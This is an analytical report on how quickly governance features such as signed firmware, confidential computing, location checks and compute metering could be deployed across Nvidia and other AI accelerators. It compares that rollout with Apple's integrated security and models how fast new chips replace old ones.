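Pointer authentication gives the cleanest estimate, because Apple and Android had the same specification from the same date, and the best Android phones were similar to iPhones in price and release cycle. Apple was a little over three years ahead, and its control of both the processor and the software probably accounts for most of that lead. The Mac comparison gives a similar figure. Apple took about two years longer to cover the Mac range than the iPhone range, though irregular Mac updates account for some of the difference. A reasonable guess is that integration saves two to three years when a company wants a feature on by default across its new products.

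The gap between Apple and Android is larger for the separate security processor, but single-company control explains less of it. Much of the delay came from Google's own choices about when to define StrongBox and whether to require it.

There is fairly strong evidence that control by one company speeds up hardware security, at least for features that have to be on by default, because the pointer authentication, Mac and StrongBox cases all support this. The size of the effect is much less certain. Apple is the only large phone maker that has controlled all these layers for the whole period, so it is hard to separate the effect of its integration from that of its managers' unusual interest in security. The Pixel 11 shows that another company with similar control can still ship a phone before the feature is ready.

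## Which parts of an AI server Nvidia controls

Integration seems to have saved Apple two to three years. Whether Nvidia could gain as much depends on how much of an AI server it controls, and by value it controls most of one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sales of AI chips, cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100 GPUs sold for about 38% more than the GPUs alone, so the GPUs made up nearly three quarters of the price. But the rest of the price covers parts such as the main processor and the board, and either can keep a security feature from working.

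### From the chip to the data center

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Does the calculations for AI models | Nvidia designs it and TSMC manufactures it |
| The accelerator's root of trust and signed firmware | Make sure that the GPU starts with approved code | Nvidia |
| Driver | Lets other software use the GPU | Nvidia |
| GPU attestation service | Checks signed statements from GPUs | Nvidia |
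| Server board and management controller | Connect the parts, and let staff restart or update the machine from elsewhere | Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, cloud companies, or Nvidia |
| Main processor (CPU) | Runs the operating system and sends work to the GPU | Intel, AMD or Nvidia |
| Cloud software | Divides machines among customers | Cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
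| Operator | Runs the data center and its network, and decides when to install updates | Cloud companies, AI developers and others |

Nvidia firmly controls the parts in the top half of this table, but even for those it depends on operators to install its updates. Apple also lets iPhone owners delay updates, but it offers them to each owner directly. A data center may keep an old driver for months because a new one could disrupt its customers' work.

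An iPhone's roots of trust all come from Apple, while a server's come from several companies. Nvidia builds one into each GPU, and the maker of the main processor builds in another. A cloud company may add its own, as Google does with its Titan chip, which checks how a server starts. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* also lists Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. A signed statement from the GPU can show that the GPU's firmware is approved, but not what is running on the board or the main processor.

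Nvidia has been taking control of more of the parts in the bottom half of the table. In the H100's time, most customers bought their servers from other companies. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in only 20% of its data-center revenue. With the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia began selling most of its GPUs as part of a larger design that includes its own main processor, Grace. The most popular version by far is the NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also uses Nvidia's own processors. Google Cloud rents out this rack as "bare metal", without the layer of software that normally divides a machine among several customers.

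Nvidia therefore designs much more of a typical AI server than it did in 2023, but it still doesn't assemble or run most AI servers. Server makers sell some of the Grace and Blackwell systems, and cloud companies put others together themselves. If a feature needs changes to the GPU, the processor and the links between them, Nvidia can now plan all three together for its own racks, much as Apple does for a phone. But the rack's design makes little difference when a feature depends on someone changing a network setting in a data center in Malaysia.

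### Who must act before a feature works

The table below shows how many parties must act before each of four features works on a new machine. It leaves out TSMC, which manufactures chips to Nvidia's and Apple's designs.

| Feature | Who must act | Parties | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware on the GPU | Nvidia | 1 | iPhone |
| Confidential computing on a rented server | Nvidia, the CPU maker, the server maker, the cloud company and the customer | 5 | Android |
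| Location verification in software | Nvidia, the operator and the export-control agency | 3 | iPhone, if the operator cooperates |
| On-chip metering of computation | Nvidia and a regulator, plus the operator in some designs | 2 or 3 | iPhone |

The numbers can change with the design. If a rack used Nvidia's own CPU, for example, Nvidia would also be the CPU maker. If a regulator didn't want to rely on Nvidia's timing servers for location checks, someone else would have to run the servers.

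#### Signed firmware

Nvidia writes the firmware, holds the signing key and designs the circuit that checks the firmware, so new chips can leave the factory with this check already working. No server maker or cloud company has to agree. Apple was in the same position with the Secure Enclave's startup code.

Nvidia has less control over chips already in use than over new ones. The operator has to install any new firmware, and if the server comes from a company such as Dell, the update may have to go through that company first. A change that Nvidia can make alone on a new chip could therefore also require the server maker and the operator to act when the chip is already in use.

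#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing with a GPU has more parts because the customer's data passes through the main processor on its way to the GPU. If the operator could read the data there, protecting it inside the GPU would be pointless. A typical session works like this:

1. The main processor isolates the customer's virtual machine, a software version of a separate computer, so that the operator can't read its memory. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV.
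2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The processor signs a statement about the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one about itself and its firmware.
4. The customer checks both statements, and only then sends any secret data.

Nvidia can do its share of confidential computing in the GPU, the driver and the attestation service, but someone else must choose a suitable processor, turn on the right settings and offer the result to customers. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* shows operators how to set up H100 servers, including how to run a test attestation of the GPU. The security company CENSUS examined such machines on Google Cloud through a private preview, using Intel's attestation service for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU.

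The feature was also slow to spread across the cloud. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022. When Google Cloud later offered confidential machines with the chip, its *From clicks to clusters* listed only one machine type, with one GPU, in three locations. The H100 supported the feature wherever Google had installed it, but most customers could use it only where Google had prepared everything else. That is very similar to an Android phone whose chip supports a function that the layers above it don't.

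#### Apple's requests on Google's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best public example of how these parts fit together. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple launched it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centers, so the company could design the whole system. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google Cloud and run on Nvidia GPUs.

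The new system combines security hardware from three companies:

- Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs run the AI models in a TEE. According to NVIDIA, they can also prove that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with them.
- Intel's processors use TDX to isolate the virtual machines.
- Google's Titan chips check the startup process and the hardware of each server, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, explain for Google.

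Apple is the relying party, through its customers' devices. Before a phone sends a request, the server must present signed evidence of what software it is running. The phone checks this against a public log of Private Cloud Compute software and sends the request only if Apple has approved the software. Google owns the servers, but if it changes the approved software, phones won't send them requests.

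NVIDIA says that with its confidential computing technology, nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at a user's data. Apple decided not to rely on confidential computing alone, because an attacker with special access to the server might work out secrets from side effects such as timing. Apple therefore also checks the software outside the virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have to trust without checking. Apple and Google engineers built an open-source version of that software so that outsiders can inspect it.

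Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system. Anyone can add a genuine-looking server to a data center, and this record lets Apple notice one that shouldn't be there. An export-control agency would need a similar record for AI chips. If it knew which chips existed and who had bought them, it could at least investigate when one stopped replying.

Using several suppliers has a security advantage. For any part that could leak users' data, Apple requires the evidence to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromised only Intel, Nvidia or Google could not break the chain of trust. Apple's claim is a little narrower, since it covers only the parts that could leak data and doesn't say which companies' roots protect each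 part. The principle is still a good one for governance. If Nvidia supplied every layer, fewer companies would have to act, but a single flaw or leaked Nvidia key might let an attacker fake all the evidence.

This may be a reason not to want Nvidia to become too much like Apple. The Private Cloud Compute machines use Intel processors, although most Blackwell GPUs come with Nvidia's Grace processors. Neither Apple nor Google explains the choice. It may have depended more on which processors already worked with Google's security software than on a wish for independent suppliers.

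The project also shows that several companies can move quickly when they want the same thing. Apple announced the new system five months after its wider agreement with Google, which InfoQ dates to January 2026. The engineers may have started well before January, and they could build on parts that Intel, Nvidia and Google already sold. The system was also incomplete when Apple announced it, with the full set of protections due to be added gradually over the summer. But Android took four years to go from using secure hardware for keys to having a common way to prove it, so even a year or two would have been fast by comparison.

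Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, argues that Apple's motive was commercial, because it needed Google's AI technology but had to protect its own reputation for privacy. Whatever the motive, all four companies gained from a successful check. The operator of a data center with smuggled chips would not, so we can learn little from Apple's experience about how to get evidence from an unwilling operator.

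#### Location verification

A location check involves fewer companies than confidential computing because the GPU can sign the reply itself. Intel and AMD don't have to add anything to their processors. Nvidia could supply the signing software and the timing servers, and it already reaches data centers through Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring service. The only other parties are the operator, who must install the software and let the signals through, and the agency that uses the results.

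As with Apple's App Attest, one company could supply nearly all the technology, and an update could bring it to many existing GPUs.

Five operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five agreed to run location checks, the checks would cover most of the largest data centers. The five companies' share of Nvidia's chips may be lower than 71%, though, because that figure includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves.

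That is also the less useful 71% for catching smugglers, because an export-control agency already has a fairly good idea of where Microsoft keeps its GPUs. The agency would learn much more from locating the GPUs of a little-known company that bought 2,400 of them through a reseller, but that company is also the most likely to block the signal. Location verification therefore resembles the iPhone only in how few suppliers it needs.

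#### Metering computation

On-chip metering would measure how much computation a chip does, so that a regulator could tell whether someone had trained a very large AI model. Ansari compares three ways to build it, which require different companies to act.

One design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance of computation and shuts off essential circuits when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Nvidia could add the blocks without asking the makers of the board or the processor. A regulator or Nvidia would issue the licenses.

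Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but all the chip's traffic would have to pass through the extra processor, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. The enclosure might also need changes to the board or the cooling, in which case server makers would have to take part.

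The cheapest option is to reuse the counters that the H100 already has and add a limit set by a license. Nvidia might be able to do this in firmware, but operators would have to install it, and the counters would be easier to tamper with.

In all three cases, Nvidia has to do most of the early work, so metering is closer to the iPhone's situation than to Android's. More parties are involved if a regulator wants a count for a whole training run. A large run uses thousands of chips, sometimes from more than one cloud company, and someone has to add up the chips' counts without including the same work twice.

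The number of parties a feature needs is a poor predictor of how soon it will arrive. Customers can already use confidential computing, which needs five parties, while metering, which might need only two, still has no working prototype. Until metering exists, regulators could get a rough measure of chip use from cloud companies, which already record each customer's hours on each chip for billing. Ansari considers this possible now, and it needs nothing from Nvidia. However, it misses companies that own their chips, and a customer can split its work among several clouds.

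### Nvidia's share of AI computing power

A feature that Nvidia put into every new chip still wouldn't cover the chips that other companies design. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents because a simple count would treat weak and strong chips alike. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is the number of simple operations it can do each second divided by the number an H100 can do. Google's seventh-generation chip can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

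Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this measure for shipments in the last quarter of 2025. It gives a share only for Nvidia, but the others follow from the totals:

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

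These figures look more precise than they are. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of this kind, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, so it is unclear whether AMD or Amazon shipped more. The measure is also based on chips' specifications, and actual performance can differ.

Nvidia's share may well have fallen since then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. To stay as far ahead of Google as before, Nvidia would have had to ship about 6 million that quarter, which it may have done, since demand for its chips has also grown very quickly.

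Nvidia probably supplies about three fifths of new AI computing power. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity doubles about every seven months, so recent shipments soon make up most of the chips in use. Nvidia's share is much larger than Apple's share of phones, but a governance feature on Nvidia's chips alone would still leave out a large part of the world's AI computing power.

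### Google and Amazon

Google is closer to Apple's position than Nvidia is. It designs AI accelerators called tensor processing units (TPUs), trains its own AI models on them, runs the data centers that hold most of them and writes the cloud software. It also has its own security chip, Titan, and main processor, Axion. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. Amazon has a similar arrangement with its Trainium chips.

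Neither Nvidia nor Google does everything itself. Google sets the overall design of a TPU, but Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. Still, if Google agreed to report how much computation its TPUs do, it would need help from far fewer other companies than Nvidia would. It could also locate the chips without a signal from them, at least while they stay in its own buildings. However, a regulator would have to rely on evidence supplied by the company it was inspecting.

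Integration has not put Google ahead on confidential computing. Google Cloud was already renting out confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 when Google announced the TPU 8tx in November 2026. Google and AMD call the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing in hardware. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* points out that the system relies on a main processor from AMD. That processor checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before letting it use protected memory. Google hasn't said why it didn't use Axion. TechRadar suggests that the confidential computing system Google had already tested works only with AMD and Intel processors, and that repeating those tests for Axion would have delayed the product.

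Apple was also late with outside checking, perhaps for a similar reason. A company that runs its own chips in its own buildings has less need to prove anything about them to outsiders. Nvidia has always sold its chips to other companies, some of which rent them to customers who don't trust the operator.

Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has begun letting some of its nearly 100 TPU customers put the chips in their own data centers. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud. Once TPUs are in other companies' buildings, Google will face some of Nvidia's problems, including how to tell where a chip is.

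### Chip makers that Nvidia can't bind

None of these companies has to follow Nvidia. AMD or any newcomer could sell accelerators without a governance feature and advertise its absence. The US government could at least apply the same rule to AMD, Google and Amazon, which are all American.

It has much less power over Huawei and other Chinese chip makers. Huawei accounted for only about 3% of the five companies' shipments at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant sales outside China. A feature on Nvidia's chips could therefore cover most of the AI computing power sold in the rest of the world, especially if Google and AMD adopted it too. But China is where US officials most want to limit access to AI chips, and a Chinese company that didn't want a monitored Nvidia chip could buy a Huawei chip instead, if Huawei could make enough.

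## How quickly new chips replace old ones in phones and data centers

When Nvidia adds a hardware feature to its new chips, the accelerators already in data centers lack it, so coverage depends on how fast new chips come to outnumber old ones. Most people who buy a phone are replacing one, while data centers have mostly added new chips and kept the old ones running.

### Replacement and growth

Suppose a country has 100 million phones in use, each phone lasts four years, and sales are the same every month. Owners then replace 25 million phones a year. If every new phone has a certain feature, a quarter of the phones in use have it after one year, half after two years, 90% after 43 months and all of them after four years. The Secure Enclave fits this simple model quite well, since it also took about two years to reach half of the iPhones in use.

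Now suppose there are a million accelerators, the number doubles every 10 months, and nobody throws any away. After 10 months there are 2 million. The added million all have the feature, so coverage is 50%. After 20 months there are 4 million, and 3 million of them have it. The old chips' share halves each time the total doubles. If the total doubles every D months, the share with the feature after t months is:

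1 − 2^(−t/D)

With D = 10, new chips make up 81% of the total after 24 months and 90% after 33, even though the original million are still running.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) cites a doubling time of 10 months for the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Newer estimates also cover the other large chip designers. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 7 months, with a likely range of 6 to 8, from sales between 2022 and 2025. The latest estimate is 9 months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 7-month figure is lower partly because it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

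| Case | Half covered after | Covered after two years | 90% covered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, constant number, four-year life | 24 months | 50% | 43 months |
| Accelerators, doubling every 7 months | 7 months | 91% | 23 months |
| Accelerators, doubling every 9 months | 9 months | 84% | 30 months |
| Accelerators, doubling every 10 months | 10 months | 81% | 33 months |

Nvidia therefore has an advantage over Apple at this stage. If recent growth continues, a feature added to every new accelerator would cover half of the world's AI computing power in about nine months, compared with about two years for the Secure Enclave to reach half of iPhones.

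The nine-month doubling time is for sales, but the formula needs the growth rate of the total computing power in use. The two rates match only if growth has been steady for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, which is equivalent to doubling every seven and a half months. The amount of new computing power grew 2.7 times that year. The total grew faster because sales had previously grown so quickly that relatively few old chips were in use. If sales keep doubling every nine months, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate, so nine months is a better guide to the next few years than seven and a half.

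### Counting chips or computing power

All these doubling times measure computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is more powerful. For example, one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 4.7 million AI chips sold by Nvidia between the start of 2022 and the end of September 2024, with the combined computing power of 3.5 million H100s. A year later, the total number of chips sold since the start of 2022 had roughly doubled to 9.2 million, and their computing power had roughly tripled to the equivalent of 10.7 million H100s.

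The same figures can show what would have happened to a feature that Nvidia introduced in October 2024, when the first Blackwell chips were going on sale. The table gives its share of everything Nvidia had sold since 2022, one year later:

| Where Nvidia puts the feature | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| On every chip sold from October 2024 | 49% | 68% |
| Only on Blackwell chips | 25% | 54% |

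The second row is more realistic for a feature that needs new circuits. Nvidia kept selling its previous generation, Hopper, after Blackwell came out, much as Apple kept selling the iPhone 5c. A year later, Hopper still made up about 14% of the chips Nvidia sold, though Blackwell already accounted for more than half of the computing power.

The doubling model may not hold for the number of chips. Nvidia sold about 1.2 million chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, although the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter almost doubled. If Nvidia kept adding a million chips a quarter to the 9.2 million it had already sold, the new chips would take more than two years to make up half the total, which is no faster than in phones. But chip numbers can also grow quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of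 2026 than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

A regulator that wants to know who could train a very powerful model should probably measure the replacement of old chips by computing power. An inspector who has to account for every exported chip needs to count the chips themselves, and should expect replacement to take longer by that measure.

New chips may matter even more for running AI models, as opposed to training them, than their basic speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing that fast, a feature added to every new chip would cover 90% of it in 18 months.

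### From a decision to wide coverage

Before any of this can begin, someone has to develop the feature. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for adequate hardware security gives these totals, assuming that computing power doubles every nine months:

| Coverage of AI computing power | If development takes 18 months | If development takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 years 3 months | 4 years 9 months |
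| 90% | 4 years | 6 years 6 months |

If leading chip companies had committed to the work in December 2026, coverage would reach 90% between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2033. A 10-month doubling time would delay this by only three months. Measuring coverage by the number of chips would add about another year, if that number doubles about every 12 months, as Nvidia's total did in the year to September 2025.

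These totals are optimistic because they are based on every chip company adding the feature to its whole range on the first day. Petrie, who proposes building thousands of small off-switches into each chip, acknowledges that hardware "typically takes years to design and manufacture" and that new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones.

#### The further four years

Ansari's total of five and a half to eight years includes a further four years for wide deployment. CNAS's summary of its report gives a specific time only for development. It says that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

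The further four years may have come from a different estimate. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes from a CNAS table an estimate of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips. A reader could mistake the difference between the two figures for deployment time, though this is only a guess.

Ansari's total of four years is long at recent growth rates. If computing power doubles every nine months, coverage would be over 97% after four years. Reaching 90% would take about four years if computing power doubled only every 14 months. A complete replacement also takes four years when the number of chips stays constant and each lasts four years, as with the phones above. Ansari's total is therefore reasonable for planning if growth slows down, but it doesn't describe the past few years well.

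#### The cost of waiting

A security feature's share of computing power rises at the same speed whenever it arrives, but because total computing power is growing fast, a late start leaves much more of it without the feature. Looking only at the share therefore understates the harm of a delay. If AI computing power doubles every nine months, the world would have four times today's amount after 18 months of development and about 40 times after four years. The slower schedule would leave about ten times as much computing power without the feature.

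To save time, CNAS suggests requiring the security features in the most powerful chips before anyone needs to use them. If a need arose, governments would only have to wait for the features to be switched on. However, chip owners would have to accept the hardware before anyone had decided how the features would be used, and Nvidia's objections to built-in controls would fully apply.

### Features that are optional

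The calculation so far assumes that every new chip has the feature and every owner uses it. Without those assumptions, the result is multiplied by the share of new computing power that has the feature, and then by the fraction of that share on which the feature is switched on. The table below uses a nine-month doubling time and assumes that Nvidia supplies 60% of new computing power.

| Who has the feature | Switched on | Covered after two years | Highest possible coverage |
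|---|---|---|---|
| All new accelerators | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| All new Nvidia chips | 100% | 51% | 60% |
| All new Nvidia chips | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| All new Nvidia chips | 10% | 5% | 6% |

The last column matters most because its figures won't rise with time. If half of Nvidia's customers switch on a feature, it will never cover more than 30% of the world's AI computing power, however quickly they buy new chips. Nvidia could raise that figure to 60% by making the feature compulsory, but only other chip makers could raise it further.

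Low figures like these are realistic for an optional feature. Android's StrongBox reached 11.5% of the higher-memory Android devices of 2024. If a governance feature reached the same share of new accelerators, it would cover about 10% of computing power after two years.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the owners who switch the feature on are a random sample. Since smugglers would leave it off, an export-control agency could cover 25% of the world's AI computing power but almost none of the chips it was looking for.

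### Old chips and slower growth

A small share of old chips can still be a lot of computing power. When coverage reaches 90%, the remaining 10% consists of chips that predate the feature and are still in use. Nvidia sold about 10.7 million H100-equivalents up to September 2025. One percent of that is about 107,000, and O'Gara and colleagues gave 100,000 H100s in 2025 as a typical number for training the most advanced models.

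Old chips stay in demand, too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. By then, the newer Blackwell chips made up more than half of the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022. This is partly because buyers need time to install new chips. Long-term contracts also keep old ones in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on such contracts, so the chips remain in its fleet for several years.

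These chips may become inadequate for the largest training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubles about every six months, faster than total computing power grows. A cluster that could train one of the best models in 2025 would be far too small to train one in 2028. But better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, which Ansari lists among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. Old chips should therefore become less useful for building the most advanced model, but they may become more useful for building a less advanced model that is still dangerous.

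#### If growth slows

People disagree about how long AI chips last, but at present it makes little difference. If every chip lasts L months, the share with the feature becomes:

(1 − 2^(−t/D)) / (1 − 2^(−L/D))

With a nine-month doubling time, new chips would make up 85% of the total after two years if chips last five years, and 90% if they last three. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its estimates because chips sold in the last two years would be a large majority of the total even if none ever wore out.

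Service life becomes important when growth slows. If computing power doubled only every two years and chips lasted five, 90% coverage would take 47 months instead of 29. With no growth, it would take 54 months, and new chips would spread through data centers as they would through phones with an unusually long life. Including development time, the total would then be 6 to 8½ years.

Growth has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of its newest chips, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The model works for the next two or three years if growth stays near its recent rate, but it is much less reliable for a feature that won't ship until 2030.

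#### Where the old chips are

Worldwide coverage can also hide large gaps between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. Coverage could therefore reach 90% worldwide while staying at zero in China.

Smuggling would make such a gap more likely. A smuggler who learned that new chips report their location would have reason to buy older ones, and might pay more for them. That demand could keep old chips running longer than their owners had planned and move them out of the large data centers where regulators can most easily find them.

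### Updates for chips already sold

A firmware update avoids much of the wait, because it can cover old chips as well as new ones. If an update reaches a share r of the old chips and every new chip has the feature, the uncovered share after t months is:

(1 − r) × 2^(−t/D)

If the update reaches half of the old computing power, coverage starts at 50% and passes 90% after 21 months instead of 30. If it reaches 80%, coverage passes 90% after nine months. Updating existing chips can therefore save more time than any likely increase in how fast data centers buy new ones.

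Firmware may also take less time to develop. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that would use the security hardware already on AI chips, and calls it the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch. However, a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat it by breaking a single part. Petrie's newer design avoids that weakness by using thousands of separate blocks, but it works only on chips that Nvidia or another company has yet to make.

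A small number of companies could bring an update to most of the world's AI computing power. The five largest operators had about 71% of it at the end of 2025. If every chip supplier provided the update and these operators installed it on all their chips, coverage would start at that share and pass 90% after 14 months.

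## What Nvidia's own rollouts show

The dates in the last section assume that Nvidia would build a governance feature and that data centers would use it. Nvidia has already restricted owners of its GPUs by requiring signed firmware and limiting cryptocurrency mining. It has also built Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can help show where its data-center chips are.

### Signed firmware

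Since September 2014, Nvidia's new GPU designs have accepted some of their firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. The requirement began with the second-generation Maxwell chips in the GeForce GTX 970 and 980 gaming cards. Small processors inside the GPU check the signature before they let the firmware control protected functions such as clock speed.

The restriction caused the most trouble for the volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's GPUs. They had been supplying their own firmware, and the new cards no longer gave it full access. In early 2016, more than a year after the cards went on sale, Nvidia released signed firmware that let Nouveau use them for 3D graphics. It did not release the firmware for changing clock speeds, so these cards stayed at low speeds under Nouveau.

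Nvidia did not need anyone else's agreement for these rollouts. Companies such as Asus and MSI build most GeForce cards, but they depend on Nvidia for the chip and its signed firmware.

Every main GPU design Nvidia has introduced since then has kept the requirement, but the company continued to sell older designs for some time. In November 2014, it launched the K80, a data-center accelerator with older chips. Its first data-center products with the new Maxwell chips followed in the second half of 2015. It also kept selling cheap gaming cards with older chips for years. All the accelerators that matter for AI policy today came later, so the requirement covers practically all the AI computing power Nvidia has sold since 2022.

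In late 2022, the H100 became the first Nvidia GPU with a widely available way to prove remotely to outsiders what firmware it was running. This came eight years after Nvidia's first signed firmware, a gap similar to Apple's seven years between the first Secure Enclave and App Attest.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people were buying so many gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to find any. On February 18, Nvidia announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The same day, it announced a separate range of processors for miners.

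The limit suited Nvidia commercially because it could sell one product to gamers and another to miners. The mining processors had no display outputs, so miners could not later resell them to gamers. Nvidia had reason to worry about resale because a fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2018 had left the market with too many gaming cards.

Nvidia designed the limiter so that the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another. It supplied all three itself, and the companies that built the cards only had to use the new chips and label the boxes.

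The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, and in June it launched the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti with the limit. The most expensive model, the RTX 3090, never had it, and Nvidia did not slow down cards that people already owned.

Nvidia told investors that more than 80% of the desktop gaming cards it shipped from that generation in the quarter to August 1 had the limiter. Nearly all of those shipped in the following quarter had it. The limiter spread from one model to almost every new card of its generation in about eight months, while Apple took more than two years to do the same with the Secure Enclave. This comparison is biased in Nvidia's favor because the limiter needed much less new hardware. Still, the rollout shows that Nvidia can change most of a product range quickly even when other companies build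 the finished cards.

#### How well it held

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that disabled the card's limiter on some machines. It withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Nvidia later produced a revised RTX 3060 that needed a newer driver.

By August, mining software could run the limited cards at about 70% of their normal speed. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limit.

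Nvidia's limiter lasted about 15 months before someone fully defeated it, and partial bypasses worked for most of that time. The people who beat it were mostly makers of mining software, with far less money than a government-backed smuggling network.

This is a bad sign for any governance feature that has to recognize what a chip is doing, such as a meter that counts only AI training. An owner can change a program so that the chip no longer recognizes it, without touching the signed firmware. A location check is easier to enforce because it works the same way whatever the chip is computing. But Nvidia's accidental release suggests a risk to both, since one faulty driver with a valid signature can undo a restriction that outsiders have not yet broken.

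### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing Nvidia has to a governance feature on its AI accelerators. In December 2025, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had been demonstrating the software privately for some months.

#### How the service works

The service is meant to do four things:

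1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and registers it with Nvidia's service.
2. The agent sends Nvidia telemetry, meaning routine measurements such as temperature, power use and errors. It can read this information but can't change the machine's settings, and its code is open source.
3. The GPU signs a statement about its firmware and configuration, using a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service compares the statement with the values it expects and reports a pass or a fail. It does this every day, or whenever the operator asks.
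4. Nvidia's servers measure how long the machine takes to reply, which gives a rough idea of where it is.

Nvidia confirmed the first three when it announced the service's general release in May 2026. The fourth comes from the Reuters report, in which an Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as good as those of other internet location services. That should be enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but perhaps not northern Vietnam from southern China.

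It is unclear whether the released version measures location. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly registered machine has no location. The operator creates "compute zones", such as a data center or a country, and assigns machines to them. Neither the guide nor the May announcement describes a check based on reply times. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays, but Nvidia's November announcement did not explain how the service establishes location.

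It matters a great deal to an export-control agency whether a server's location comes from an assigned zone or a measured delay. A smuggler could put a server in China and assign it to a zone called "Malaysia". A measured delay would be much harder to fake, though the private lines and copied keys that O'Gara and colleagues describe might still work.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper chip such as the H100, an auditor has to rely on reports from the agent, which runs on a machine the operator controls. The H100 can sign statements for confidential computing, so the hardware does not obviously rule out attestation. In December 2025, Nvidia was still examining options for the older generations.

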